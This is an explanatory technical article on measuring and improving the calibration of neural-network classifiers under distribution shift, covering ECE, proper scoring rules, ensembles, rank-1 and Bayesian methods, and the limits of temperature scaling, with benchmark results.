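# Rank-1 Bayesian neural networks and ensembles as baselines for calibration under distribution shift

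## What does calibration mean when the data change?

Rank-1 ensembles and rank-1 Bayesian neural networks aim to produce trustworthy probabilities with little extra memory. Each method turns one network into several variants that share most of their weights, then averages the variants' predictions. Researchers developed both for classifiers, which sort an input such as a photograph into one of a fixed list of classes, and later work often uses them as baselines, the standard methods that new ones are compared against. Both methods should keep the network calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability turn out right. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) showed that calibration gets worse as the data in use differ more from the training data.

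### Logits, confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of the $C$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the predicted class, so confidence can diverge from accuracy even when the predictions stay the same.

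Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The probability on the left runs over some distribution of inputs and labels, and the whole difficulty with changing data sits in that detail. Suppose a network gets 80% of a set of sharp photographs right, all at confidence 0.8. Blur the photographs, and suppose the confidence stays at 0.8 while only half the answers are right. The weights are what they were, yet the network is now overconfident by 30 points. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, call the requirement "local to a distribution". "This network is well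 calibrated" is an incomplete sentence until it names the data.

### ECE and signed ECE

Nobody can check the definition directly, because confidence is continuous and a finite test set rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same value. The usual remedy is to sort the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and to compare, within each bin $B_m$, the fraction of correct predictions with the mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

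$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Take 100 predictions. The network makes 60 of them at confidence 0.95 and gets 85% right; it makes the other 40 at confidence 0.65 and gets 70% right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08.$$

ECE gives no hint of the direction of the error, and direction matters, since a user who relies on high-confidence answers has more to fear from overconfidence. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, therefore drop the absolute values and report a signed ECE as well:

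$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl( \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr)$$

In the example, the signed ECE is $0.6 \times (-0.10) + 0.4 \times 0.05 = -0.04$. A negative value means that the model is overconfident on average, and a positive value means that it is underconfident. The sum equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence (here $0.79 - 0.83$), so it doesn't depend on the bins. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a signed ECE near zero is hard to interpret without the ordinary ECE. Seligmann and colleagues found that the two usually have nearly the same magnitude, because most of their models err in one direction almost everywhere.

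Cancellation also means that the ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed ECE. Afrin and Shihab prove the corresponding bound for the true calibration error over a whole population. Suppose a network's accuracy and mean confidence start out equal, and under shift accuracy falls by 20 points while mean confidence falls by 5. The calibration error on the new data is then at least 0.15, however the predictions are binned.

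### What ECE misses

The choice of bins can change the ECE substantially. If all 100 predictions in the example go into a single bin, the ECE halves to 0.04, because the underconfident group offsets the overconfident one. Narrower bins avoid this mixing but hold fewer predictions, so chance has a larger effect on their observed accuracy. If a bin holds 13 predictions, each with a true 80% chance of being right, its observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 9 points on average. Because ECE takes absolute values, these differences add up across bins instead of canceling.

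Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in estimates of calibration error. They simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences followed the pattern of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and estimated its calibration error from 200 predictions at a time, using the customary 15 bins of equal width. Over a million repetitions, the estimates were systematically far above the true value of zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. With unlimited data, binning instead underestimates the true error, and the least biased number of bins grows with the sample size. Bins with equal numbers of predictions did better than bins of equal width. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, have since derived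 upper bounds on the bias for both kinds of bin and, from these, the number of bins that minimises it.

A biased estimate of calibration error can change which method ranks best. For ten trained networks, Roelofs and colleagues used each estimator to choose among three correction methods, then compared the choice with the best method according to calibration curves fitted to the data. The two matched for three networks with the standard binned error and for seven with their own estimator, which uses as many equal-sized bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin. Even so, *V-ECE* (2026) warns that existing estimators of this family have no one-sided guarantee, so a user cannot tell whether an estimate is too high or too low. The bias is far smaller with the 10,000 images in the standard CIFAR test sets than with 200, but the differences between good methods are also small.

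The idealised ECE, the version without bins, can also jump when predictions barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one whose label is always 0 and one whose label is always 1. A predictor that gives both inputs probability 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half the labels are 1. If the predictions change to 0.499 for the first input and 0.501 for the second, the ECE rises to almost 0.5, because each prediction is now compared with a label that never varies. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of calibration theory, list robustness to such small changes among four desirable properties of a calibration measure, and report that no known measure has all four. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proves that, for data with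 finitely many possible inputs, the predictors at which ECE jumps form a set of measure zero, so a predictor drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely not be one of them. Binning also removes the jump in this example if both predictions stay in the same bin, though a small change can still move a prediction near a bin's edge into the next bin.

ECE as usually computed also covers only the predicted class and pools the results over all classes, so errors on one class can offset errors on another. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) tested histogram binning, a correction that replaces each probability with the accuracy observed in its bin. After this correction, the ordinary ECE was a third of the error computed class by class on CIFAR-10, and a fifth on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Such a low ECE is expected, because histogram binning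 optimises almost exactly the quantity that ECE measures.

### Why NLL or the Brier score stands beside it

The most basic objection to ECE is that a useless classifier can get a perfect score. If a test set has ten equally common classes and a classifier gives each class probability 0.1 for every image, its confidence and accuracy are both 0.1, so its ECE is zero. Ovadia et al. and Gopalan and Hu both make this point, which is why papers report at least one proper scoring rule alongside ECE. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

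The two common ones for classifiers are the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \bigl( p(c \mid x_i) - \mathbf{1}[c = y_i] \bigr)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its true class, and $\mathbf{1}[c = y_i]$ equals 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both scores. Some papers don't divide by $C$, which makes their Brier scores ten times larger on a ten-class problem. The flat predictor has an NLL of 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, and a Brier score of 0.09. A predictor that is right 90% of the time, always at confidence 0.9 and with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other classes, also has an ECE of zero, but its NLL is 0.54 and its Brier score is 0.02.

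Proper scores can distinguish these two predictors because each score splits into a calibration error and a second term, often called refinement, that depends on how well the forecasts separate easy cases from hard ones. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) states the general form of this decomposition. A proper score alone cannot show which term improved, and a method can lower its NLL just by being more accurate. NLL, accuracy and ECE should therefore be reported together.

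NLL and the Brier score penalize mistakes differently. A prediction that gives the true class probability 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total NLL, and one that gives it one in a million adds 13.8, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. Ovadia and colleagues list this emphasis on the tails as NLL's drawback. The Brier score has a maximum for any single prediction, but they note that it is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Afrin and Shihab use the Brier score and log loss (another name for NLL) as their primary outcomes and ECE as a secondary diagnostic, which seems the right order for most purposes.

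NLL is also the usual training loss, which helps explain overconfidence. Guo and colleagues observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the test error of one 110-layer network fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its test NLL got worse, so its predicted probabilities became less accurate even though it classified more images correctly.

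### How data can change

A distribution shift can leave the list of classes unchanged. An out-of-focus photograph of a dog still has a correct label, so accuracy, NLL and ECE still apply. Ideally, as Ovadia and colleagues describe it, a network's confidence falls as its accuracy falls. Other inputs belong to classes unknown to the network. If a network trained to recognize ten kinds of animal and vehicle is shown a picture of a house number, every answer it can produce is wrong, so calibration in this sense has no meaning. Researchers instead check whether confidence is lower on inputs from unknown classes than on those from known classes. They often use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input from a known class receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen input from an unknown one.

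For shifts within known classes, most of the evidence comes from artificial corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways, each at severities from 1 to 5. The result, ImageNet-C, has four groups of corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise, impulse noise
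- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same scheme to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *AugMix* (2019) describes each CIFAR dataset as having 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, so 75 corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test set contain 750,000 images. The networks should not train on the corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how they perform on corruptions absent from their training data.

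Differences in test setup can make results hard to compare across papers. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 corruption types rather than 15 and reported results for each severity. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports only severity 5, where scores are worse. Its single 18-layer ResNet still classified 55.8% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, but had an NLL of 2.55. The flat predictor, which gives every class equal probability, would have had a better NLL of 2.30 despite being right only one time in ten.

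A corruption benchmark lets researchers increase the severity of a corruption while everything else stays fixed and the labels remain known. But real changes may not resemble snow generated by an algorithm. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets from actual applications in which the shift arises naturally, because the camera, the place or the year differs between training and test. They include wildlife photographs (iWildCam), satellite images (FMoW) and text such as Amazon reviews. Seligmann and colleagues chose WILDS for their comparison because they considered corruptions and artificial splits a poor guide to applications. Natural shifts have no adjustable severity, so it is harder to say how far the data have moved or which aspect of the change made the predictions worse.

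### Averaging over models

Most of the methods compared in the field's other experiments start from the idea that many settings of a network's weights fit the training set about equally well but may give different answers on inputs unlike the training data. A prediction that combines several of these settings should therefore be less confident on such inputs.

Bayesian statistics makes this precise. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of a network and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. One starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over weights before seeing data, and Bayes' rule combines it with the fit to the data into the posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, which favours weights that explain the data and agree with the prior. The prediction for a new input $x$ averages over the posterior:

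$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta) \, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, \theta_k)$$

The sum on the right replaces the integral with $K$ sampled networks. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The exact posterior is intractable for any network of useful size, so practical BNNs approximate it. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, typically independent Gaussians, and uses optimisation to find the member closest to the posterior. As Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a Gaussian for each weight doubles the number of parameters to learn, since every weight needs a mean and a variance. They also cite computationally intensive reference samples of the posterior, which confirm that the faster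 approximations often differ from it substantially.

A deep ensemble is a cruder method that trains several networks, typically five to ten, from different random starts and averages their predicted probabilities. Its inventors proposed it as an alternative to Bayesian methods, but Seligmann and colleagues follow later work in treating it as a rough approximation of the posterior, made up of a few isolated points in weight space, each representing a different region of good solutions. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles kept improving up to 50 networks, though five gave most of the gain. An ensemble of five requires training five networks, keeping five sets of weights in memory and running five passes per prediction.

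Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network. Dropout is a common technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. In Monte Carlo dropout, it stays on at test time, so each pass of the same input uses a slightly different network, and the prediction is the average over several passes. This saves memory and training time, but each prediction still requires repeated passes. The slightly different networks are all close to one trained solution, whereas independently trained networks can reach quite different solutions. Rank-1 networks are meant to provide several members without a full set of weights for each, by giving each member its own pair of scaling vectors for every layer.

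Why averaging lowers confidence is a matter of arithmetic. Let two members see the same image, one giving "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the other the reverse. Each has confidence 0.9, and their average has 0.5. In general, with $\bar{p}$ for the averaged prediction,

$$\max_c \bar{p}_c \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_c p_{k,c}.$$

Averaging the members' predictions gives a confidence below the members' mean confidence exactly when no class is a top choice of every member. If two members both favour "cat", at 0.95 and 0.65, the average has confidence 0.80, the mean of the two. For averaging to improve calibration under shift, the members have to disagree about the top class where they tend to be wrong, and this is not guaranteed.

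On any data, the averaged prediction's NLL and Brier score, both proper scores, are never worse than the members' mean scores, because the negative logarithm and the square are convex functions. This guarantee does not extend to ECE.

### Splitting uncertainty in two

Low confidence can have two sources. An image may be ambiguous, so that no amount of further training data would settle it; the field calls this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the members may each be sure of something different, which points to epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty about which model is right. Entropy separates the two. For a prediction $p$ it is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. The entropy of an averaged prediction splits as

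$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) + \text{JSD}(p_1, \dots, p_K).$$

The first term on the right is the members' average entropy. The remainder is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures their disagreement. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes that the JSD is never negative, by Jensen's inequality. It is zero only when all members give identical probabilities. In the cat-and-dog example, the average prediction has entropy 0.69 and each member's prediction has entropy 0.33, so the disagreement is 0.37 (calculated from unrounded entropies). Two members that both give each class a probability of 0.5 produce the same average but have no disagreement, so the averaged prediction alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

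*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains the disagreement term as mutual information, which is how much uncertainty about the label would shrink if one knew the model's parameters. For an ensemble, knowing the parameters means knowing which member to trust. Zamyatin and colleagues computed total entropy and JSD for a deep ensemble of four networks trained on CIFAR-10. The middle column below is total entropy minus JSD.

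| Test images | Total entropy | Members' average entropy | Disagreement (JSD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.136 | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 0.593 | 0.417 | 0.176 |
| SVHN (house numbers, unknown classes) | 0.829 | 0.552 | 0.277 |

Disagreement between members rises almost fivefold on corrupted images and more than sevenfold on house numbers, as the Bayesian account predicts. But the entropy of the members' own predictions rises nearly as steeply and remains the larger part of the total uncertainty throughout. Calling all of that entropy irreducible noise would be odd when the image is a sharp photograph of a house number. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models.

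*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work showing that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty perform near chance when the labels are noisy. It splits the variance of each class's probability instead of the entropy. JSD is still adequate for the narrower task of checking whether an ensemble's members differ, but it does not detect errors they share. If all members give the same wrong class a probability of 0.99, their disagreement is nearly zero, and averaging them leaves the ensemble just as confident in the mistake.

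## Why does temperature scaling fall short under shift?

Averaging several networks is an expensive way to lower confidence. Guo and colleagues proposed a much cheaper one in 2017, temperature scaling, which works on a single network after training. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence by moving the probabilities closer together, while a temperature below 1 raises it. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is the largest, so the predicted class for every input stays the same, and so does the accuracy.

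### Fitting the temperature

$T$ has to come from labelled data that the network did not train on, because its accuracy on the training images is misleadingly high. The usual choice is the temperature with the lowest NLL on $n$ held-out examples:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T > 0} \; -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i; T)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives the condition that $T^*$ has to meet:

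$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{y_i}(x_i) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{c} p_c(x_i; T^*) \, z_c(x_i)$$

At the temperature $T^*$ that minimises the held-out NLL, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected if the scaled probabilities were correct. The NLL is convex in $1/T$, so any local minimum is global. But the equality is a single equation, averaged over the held-out examples. $T^*$ will also suit new data from the same distribution, because both averages will be about the same as on the held-out examples, but this is not guaranteed when the distribution shifts.

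Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on test data from the training distribution. They found that modern deep networks were much more overconfident than older ones, and that fitting a single number was enough to make their predictions well calibrated. Temperature scaling has been the default correction ever since.

### A two-class example

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the two logits:

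$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose that every clean photograph gets a gap of 4 and that the classifier is right on 88% of them. Without scaling its confidence is 0.98, ten points too high. When all gaps are equal, the fitting condition reduces to "confidence equals accuracy", and solving for the temperature with accuracy $a$ gives

$$T = \frac{g}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)} = \frac{4}{\ln(0.88/0.12)} \approx 2.$$

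At $T = 2$ the confidence is 0.88 and the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

Blurring the photographs reduces the gap to 3 and accuracy to 0.60. With $T$ still at 2, the confidence is 0.82, which is 22 points too high but still better than the unscaled network's 0.95. By the same formula, the right temperature for the blurred photographs is $3/\ln(0.60/0.40)$, or about 7.4. Using 7.4 for all photographs would lower the confidence on clean ones to 0.63, well below their accuracy of 0.88.

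The blur shrank the gap between the logits by only a quarter, while the log-odds of a correct answer fell much further, from 2.0 to 0.4. For $T = 2$ to remain correct, the gap would have had to drop to about 0.8. A fixed temperature keeps predictions calibrated under shift only if the gap shrinks in proportion to those log-odds, and nothing in ordinary training ensures this.

In an ensemble of four such networks without scaling, all four favour the same class on a clean photograph, and the average confidence stays at 0.98. On a blurred one, three might favour one class and the fourth the other, each at 0.95, which gives the majority class an average of 0.73. If the accuracies are still 0.88 and 0.60, the ensemble is overconfident by 10 points on clean photographs and 13 on blurred ones, compared with errors of 0 and 22 points for the scaled network. The scaled network is therefore better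 calibrated on clean data but worse under shift, provided that the ensemble's members start to disagree as the images get worse.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues tested this on a large scale. They compared a plain network with six alternatives: the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, a Bayesian network fitted by variational inference, and two reduced versions that apply dropout or variational inference to the last layer only. The data came from several kinds of task:

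- MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways by growing amounts
- CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 80 corrupted test sets each
- 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty discussion groups, where the network learned to sort posts from ten groups and then met posts from the other ten, as well as text from an unrelated corpus
- Criteo, 37 million records of online advertisements and whether someone clicked on them, where they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values

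The table gives the ECE quartiles over all the shifted test sets, with the median NLL in the last column.

| Data | Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | NLL, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 1.120 |
| | temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.871 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.771 |
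| | deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.653 |
| ImageNet | plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 2.912 |
| | temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 2.837 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 3.046 |
| | deep ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 2.446 |
| Criteo | plain network | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.788 |
| | temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.829 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.577 |
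| | deep ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.552 |

CIFAR-10 shows the same crossover as the two-class example. Temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but the ensemble is ahead by the median, and at the upper quartile its ECE is 0.110, compared with 0.180 for the scaled network. On ImageNet the ensemble leads at every quartile, and its ECE rises much more slowly. Scaling still helps as the shift grows, since it beats the plain network throughout on both image sets.

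On the advertising data, temperature scaling made both calibration and the Brier score worse than leaving the network unscaled. This can happen if the network is slightly underconfident on clean data, because the fitted temperature is then below 1 and scaling raises confidence when it should be lower under shift. The ensemble's ECE was also no better than the unscaled network's, although its NLL was much lower. The calibration component of the Brier score was better for the ensemble over most of the range of shifts, so the two measures of calibration disagree on this dataset. Dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than about 60% of the categorical values were random.

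Ovadia and colleagues tested whether predictions became less certain on the posts from unfamiliar newsgroups. Temperature scaling hardly raised the entropy of predictions on these posts, and only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy. But on house numbers shown to the CIFAR-10 networks, scaling gave the highest entropy of any method. On bacterial DNA sequences, ensembles again did best and dropout beat scaling. But when known and unknown bacteria were mixed, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with confidence of at least 0.9.

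An ensemble of ten networks has ten times the parameters of a single network, so its advantage might come from its size rather than from disagreement among its members. To check, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks. At medium and high shift, the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the smaller ones. This is a reasonable control, although doubling the filters doesn't match the ensemble's size.

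Averaging over many sampled predictions was not enough by itself, however. On CIFAR-10 the two last-layer methods, which both do this, had median ECEs of 0.136 and 0.135, slightly worse than the plain network's 0.127. Variational inference over more of the network did better, with a median of 0.064. On MNIST it had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier score under strong shift. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet or on the text network. Their ImageNet results also only partly support their description of dropout as consistently better than temperature scaling. Dropout had the lower ECE there, but its NLL and Brier score were worse than even the plain network's.

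The compared methods also need very different amounts of computing resources, since temperature scaling adds only one parameter to the network and almost no computation. Ovadia and colleagues called it a key research challenge to match the best methods' performance under shift with fewer computing resources.

### Recent tests on satellite images and language models

The networks in that benchmark are small by current standards, and practitioners now often start from a pretrained model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) froze 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers trained linear classifiers on top of each encoder for four satellite-image datasets with 10 to 45 classes. They fitted $T$ on 400 clean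 images per dataset, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities.

Calibration was good on clean images, with a mean ECE of 0.034 for the satellite encoders. At cloud severity 3, accuracy averaged over all 16 encoders fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and nearly every model was overconfident. Temperature scaling barely changed the ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Because the models were already well calibrated on clean images, most of the fitted temperatures were presumably close to 1, and the cloudy images needed a far larger correction.

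At this severity, temperature scaling raised the ECE of ten encoders and lowered that of six. The encoder with the lowest ECE under cloud, at 0.09, got worse by 0.07. Mean NLL improved by about 0.20, but only because Prithvi's NLL fell by 3.3. Averaged over the other fifteen encoders, NLL was essentially unchanged.

Ensembles helped only slightly. At severity 3 they lowered the ECE for 11 of the 15 encoders tested, by about 0.04 on average for the satellite encoders, which left it at roughly 0.36. At severity 5 the ensemble made Prithvi's calibration worse. Lehmann and colleagues call these deep ensembles, but each one consists of five linear classifiers that read the same frozen features. That makes them more like the last-layer methods of 2019 than ten independent networks, which is consistent with the small gains. If cloud shifts an image's features into a region typical of the wrong class,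 all five classifiers receive the same misleading features and are unlikely to disagree.

The satellite encoders' features changed less under corruption than those of the other encoders. About 14% of their test predictions were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and involved a large displacement of the features, compared with 6% for the encoders pretrained on photographs. This evidence linking rigid features to overconfidence is correlational, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had similarly rigid features without being overconfident.

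The third method replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a distribution over functions instead of weights. It roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at about the same accuracy, but it tripled the ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. It was hard to train, and Lehmann and colleagues had to change the kernel, the function that measures how similar two inputs are, before they got results they trusted. Much of its advantage under cloud may come from being less confident everywhere, which a larger temperature would also achieve.

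Temperature scaling did better in Afrin and Shihab's experiments on language models that grade other models' answers. Eight small models estimated the probability that each answer was correct on eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, code and reading comprehension. Applying a temperature fitted on one kind of task to another lowered the Brier score by 0.147 on average and raised it in only 13% of 448 transfers. The raw probabilities were so poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.393, that almost any softening would have helped, and the ECE after scaling was still 0.281. Each transfer had only 24 test answers, so the Brier score is more reliable than the ECE here.

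The labels can also differ between fitting and use. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted $T$ on ordinary labels and compared the scaled probabilities with the spread of answers from many human annotators. For CIFAR-10 images, where people mostly agree, the temperature that best matched the annotators was about 1.3 times the fitted one, and using it improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. For judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, the ratio was 2.2 to 3.5 and the improvement was 0.045 to 0.134. Some improvement was expected because the comparison temperature minimised the same Brier score on half of the test set. But the improvements on the language data are large enough to matter for anyone who fits a temperature to majority-vote labels.

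### Can other data give a better temperature?

In all these experiments except the last, the weakness comes as much from the data used to fit $T$ as from the formula. One remedy is to fit $T$ on data that resemble the shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes several attempts. Tomani and colleagues (2021) randomly perturb the held-out images before fitting, which works to the extent that the perturbations resemble the real shift. Yu and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict the right temperature for each domain, such as each hospital or camera. This requires labelled data from several domains, and those domains have to cover the data that come later.

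The extra images don't have to resemble the shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the held-out set, about one for every ten ordinary images. A texture belongs to none of the classes, so they gave it a flat label, with probability $1/C$ for each class. Any confidence on such an image raises the loss, which pushes $T$ up. The table shows the effect of this and other choices of fitting data in the two-class example, assuming the unrelated images have a logit gap of 3.

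| Data used to fit $T$ | $T$ | Confidence on clean images (accuracy 0.88) | Confidence on blurred images (accuracy 0.60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| clean images | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| clean images plus 10% unrelated images | 2.2 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| half clean, half blurred | 3.1 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| blurred images | 7.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Each step down the table improves calibration on the blurred images, but every step after the second row also worsens it on the clean ones. This tradeoff is unavoidable when all inputs share one temperature.

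Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data. They trained six network architectures on each of eight image tasks with natural shifts, including wildlife photographs from new places, mammograms from other scanners and tissue slides from other hospitals. For single networks, corrections fitted with the texture photographs gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and the Brier score, whatever the training loss. This held even for mammograms and chest X-rays, which look nothing like photographs of textures. On five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on unshifted data. For ensembles, however, adding the textures often made calibration worse.

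A second family of methods escapes the exchange, in principle, by giving each input its own temperature. Density-aware calibration, from Tomani and colleagues (2023), measures how far an input's features lie from those of its nearest neighbours in a reference set and adjusts the temperature accordingly. Energy-based calibration, from Kim and Kwon (2024), starts from the ordinary temperature and uses the energy of the logits,

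$$F(z) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

An energy-based method fits one bell curve to the energies of correctly classified held-out images and another to the energies of misclassified and unrelated images. It then sets each input's temperature according to how well the input's energy fits each curve. If blurred photographs had different energies from other images, the method could use a temperature of 7.4 for them and 2 for the rest.

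Density-aware calibration helped a good deal on the mammograms, hurt on the tissue slides when combined with some other corrections, and made little difference on many of the other tasks. Energy-based calibration had been the strongest method on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, but it also uses unrelated images for fitting. Ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well when Roschewitz and colleagues gave it the same images. After controlling for those images, they found no significant difference between the correction methods, so the extra data mattered more than the extra flexibility.

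### Importance weighting and target labels

Importance weighting uses data from the shifted distribution without needing their labels. If $p_s$ is the density of inputs in the source data, where labels are available, and $p_t$ their density in the target data, the expected loss on the target is a weighted average over the source:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[-\log p_y(x;T)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[w(x)\,(-\log p_y(x;T))\bigr], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

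If a tenth of the held-out photographs are blurred but half of those in use are, each blurred held-out photograph gets five times its usual weight, and minimising the weighted loss gives the temperature for the new mixture. Afrin and Shihab set out two assumptions that this reweighting needs: the same input must have the same label probabilities in the source (held-out) and target (in-use) data, and every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source.

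They tested the idea with a close relative of temperature scaling that also adds a constant to the logit. When they built an artificial shift that met both assumptions, weighting lowered the target Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as with the true weights. On the real changes of task, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting. The source and target questions used such different words that a simple classifier could usually tell them apart perfectly. No source question resembled the target questions, and after the usual clipping of extreme weights, all source questions counted almost equally. Heavy image corruption should cause the same problem, since no clean photograph looks like a very noisy one.

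Unlabelled target data alone cannot guarantee calibration under shift. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a target distribution that contains a single input, whose label is positive with probability 0.25 in one case and 0.75 in another. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any procedure without target labels outputs the same probability for both, and that probability is wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of them. A method that works without target labels therefore has to assume something about how the labels relate to the inputs.

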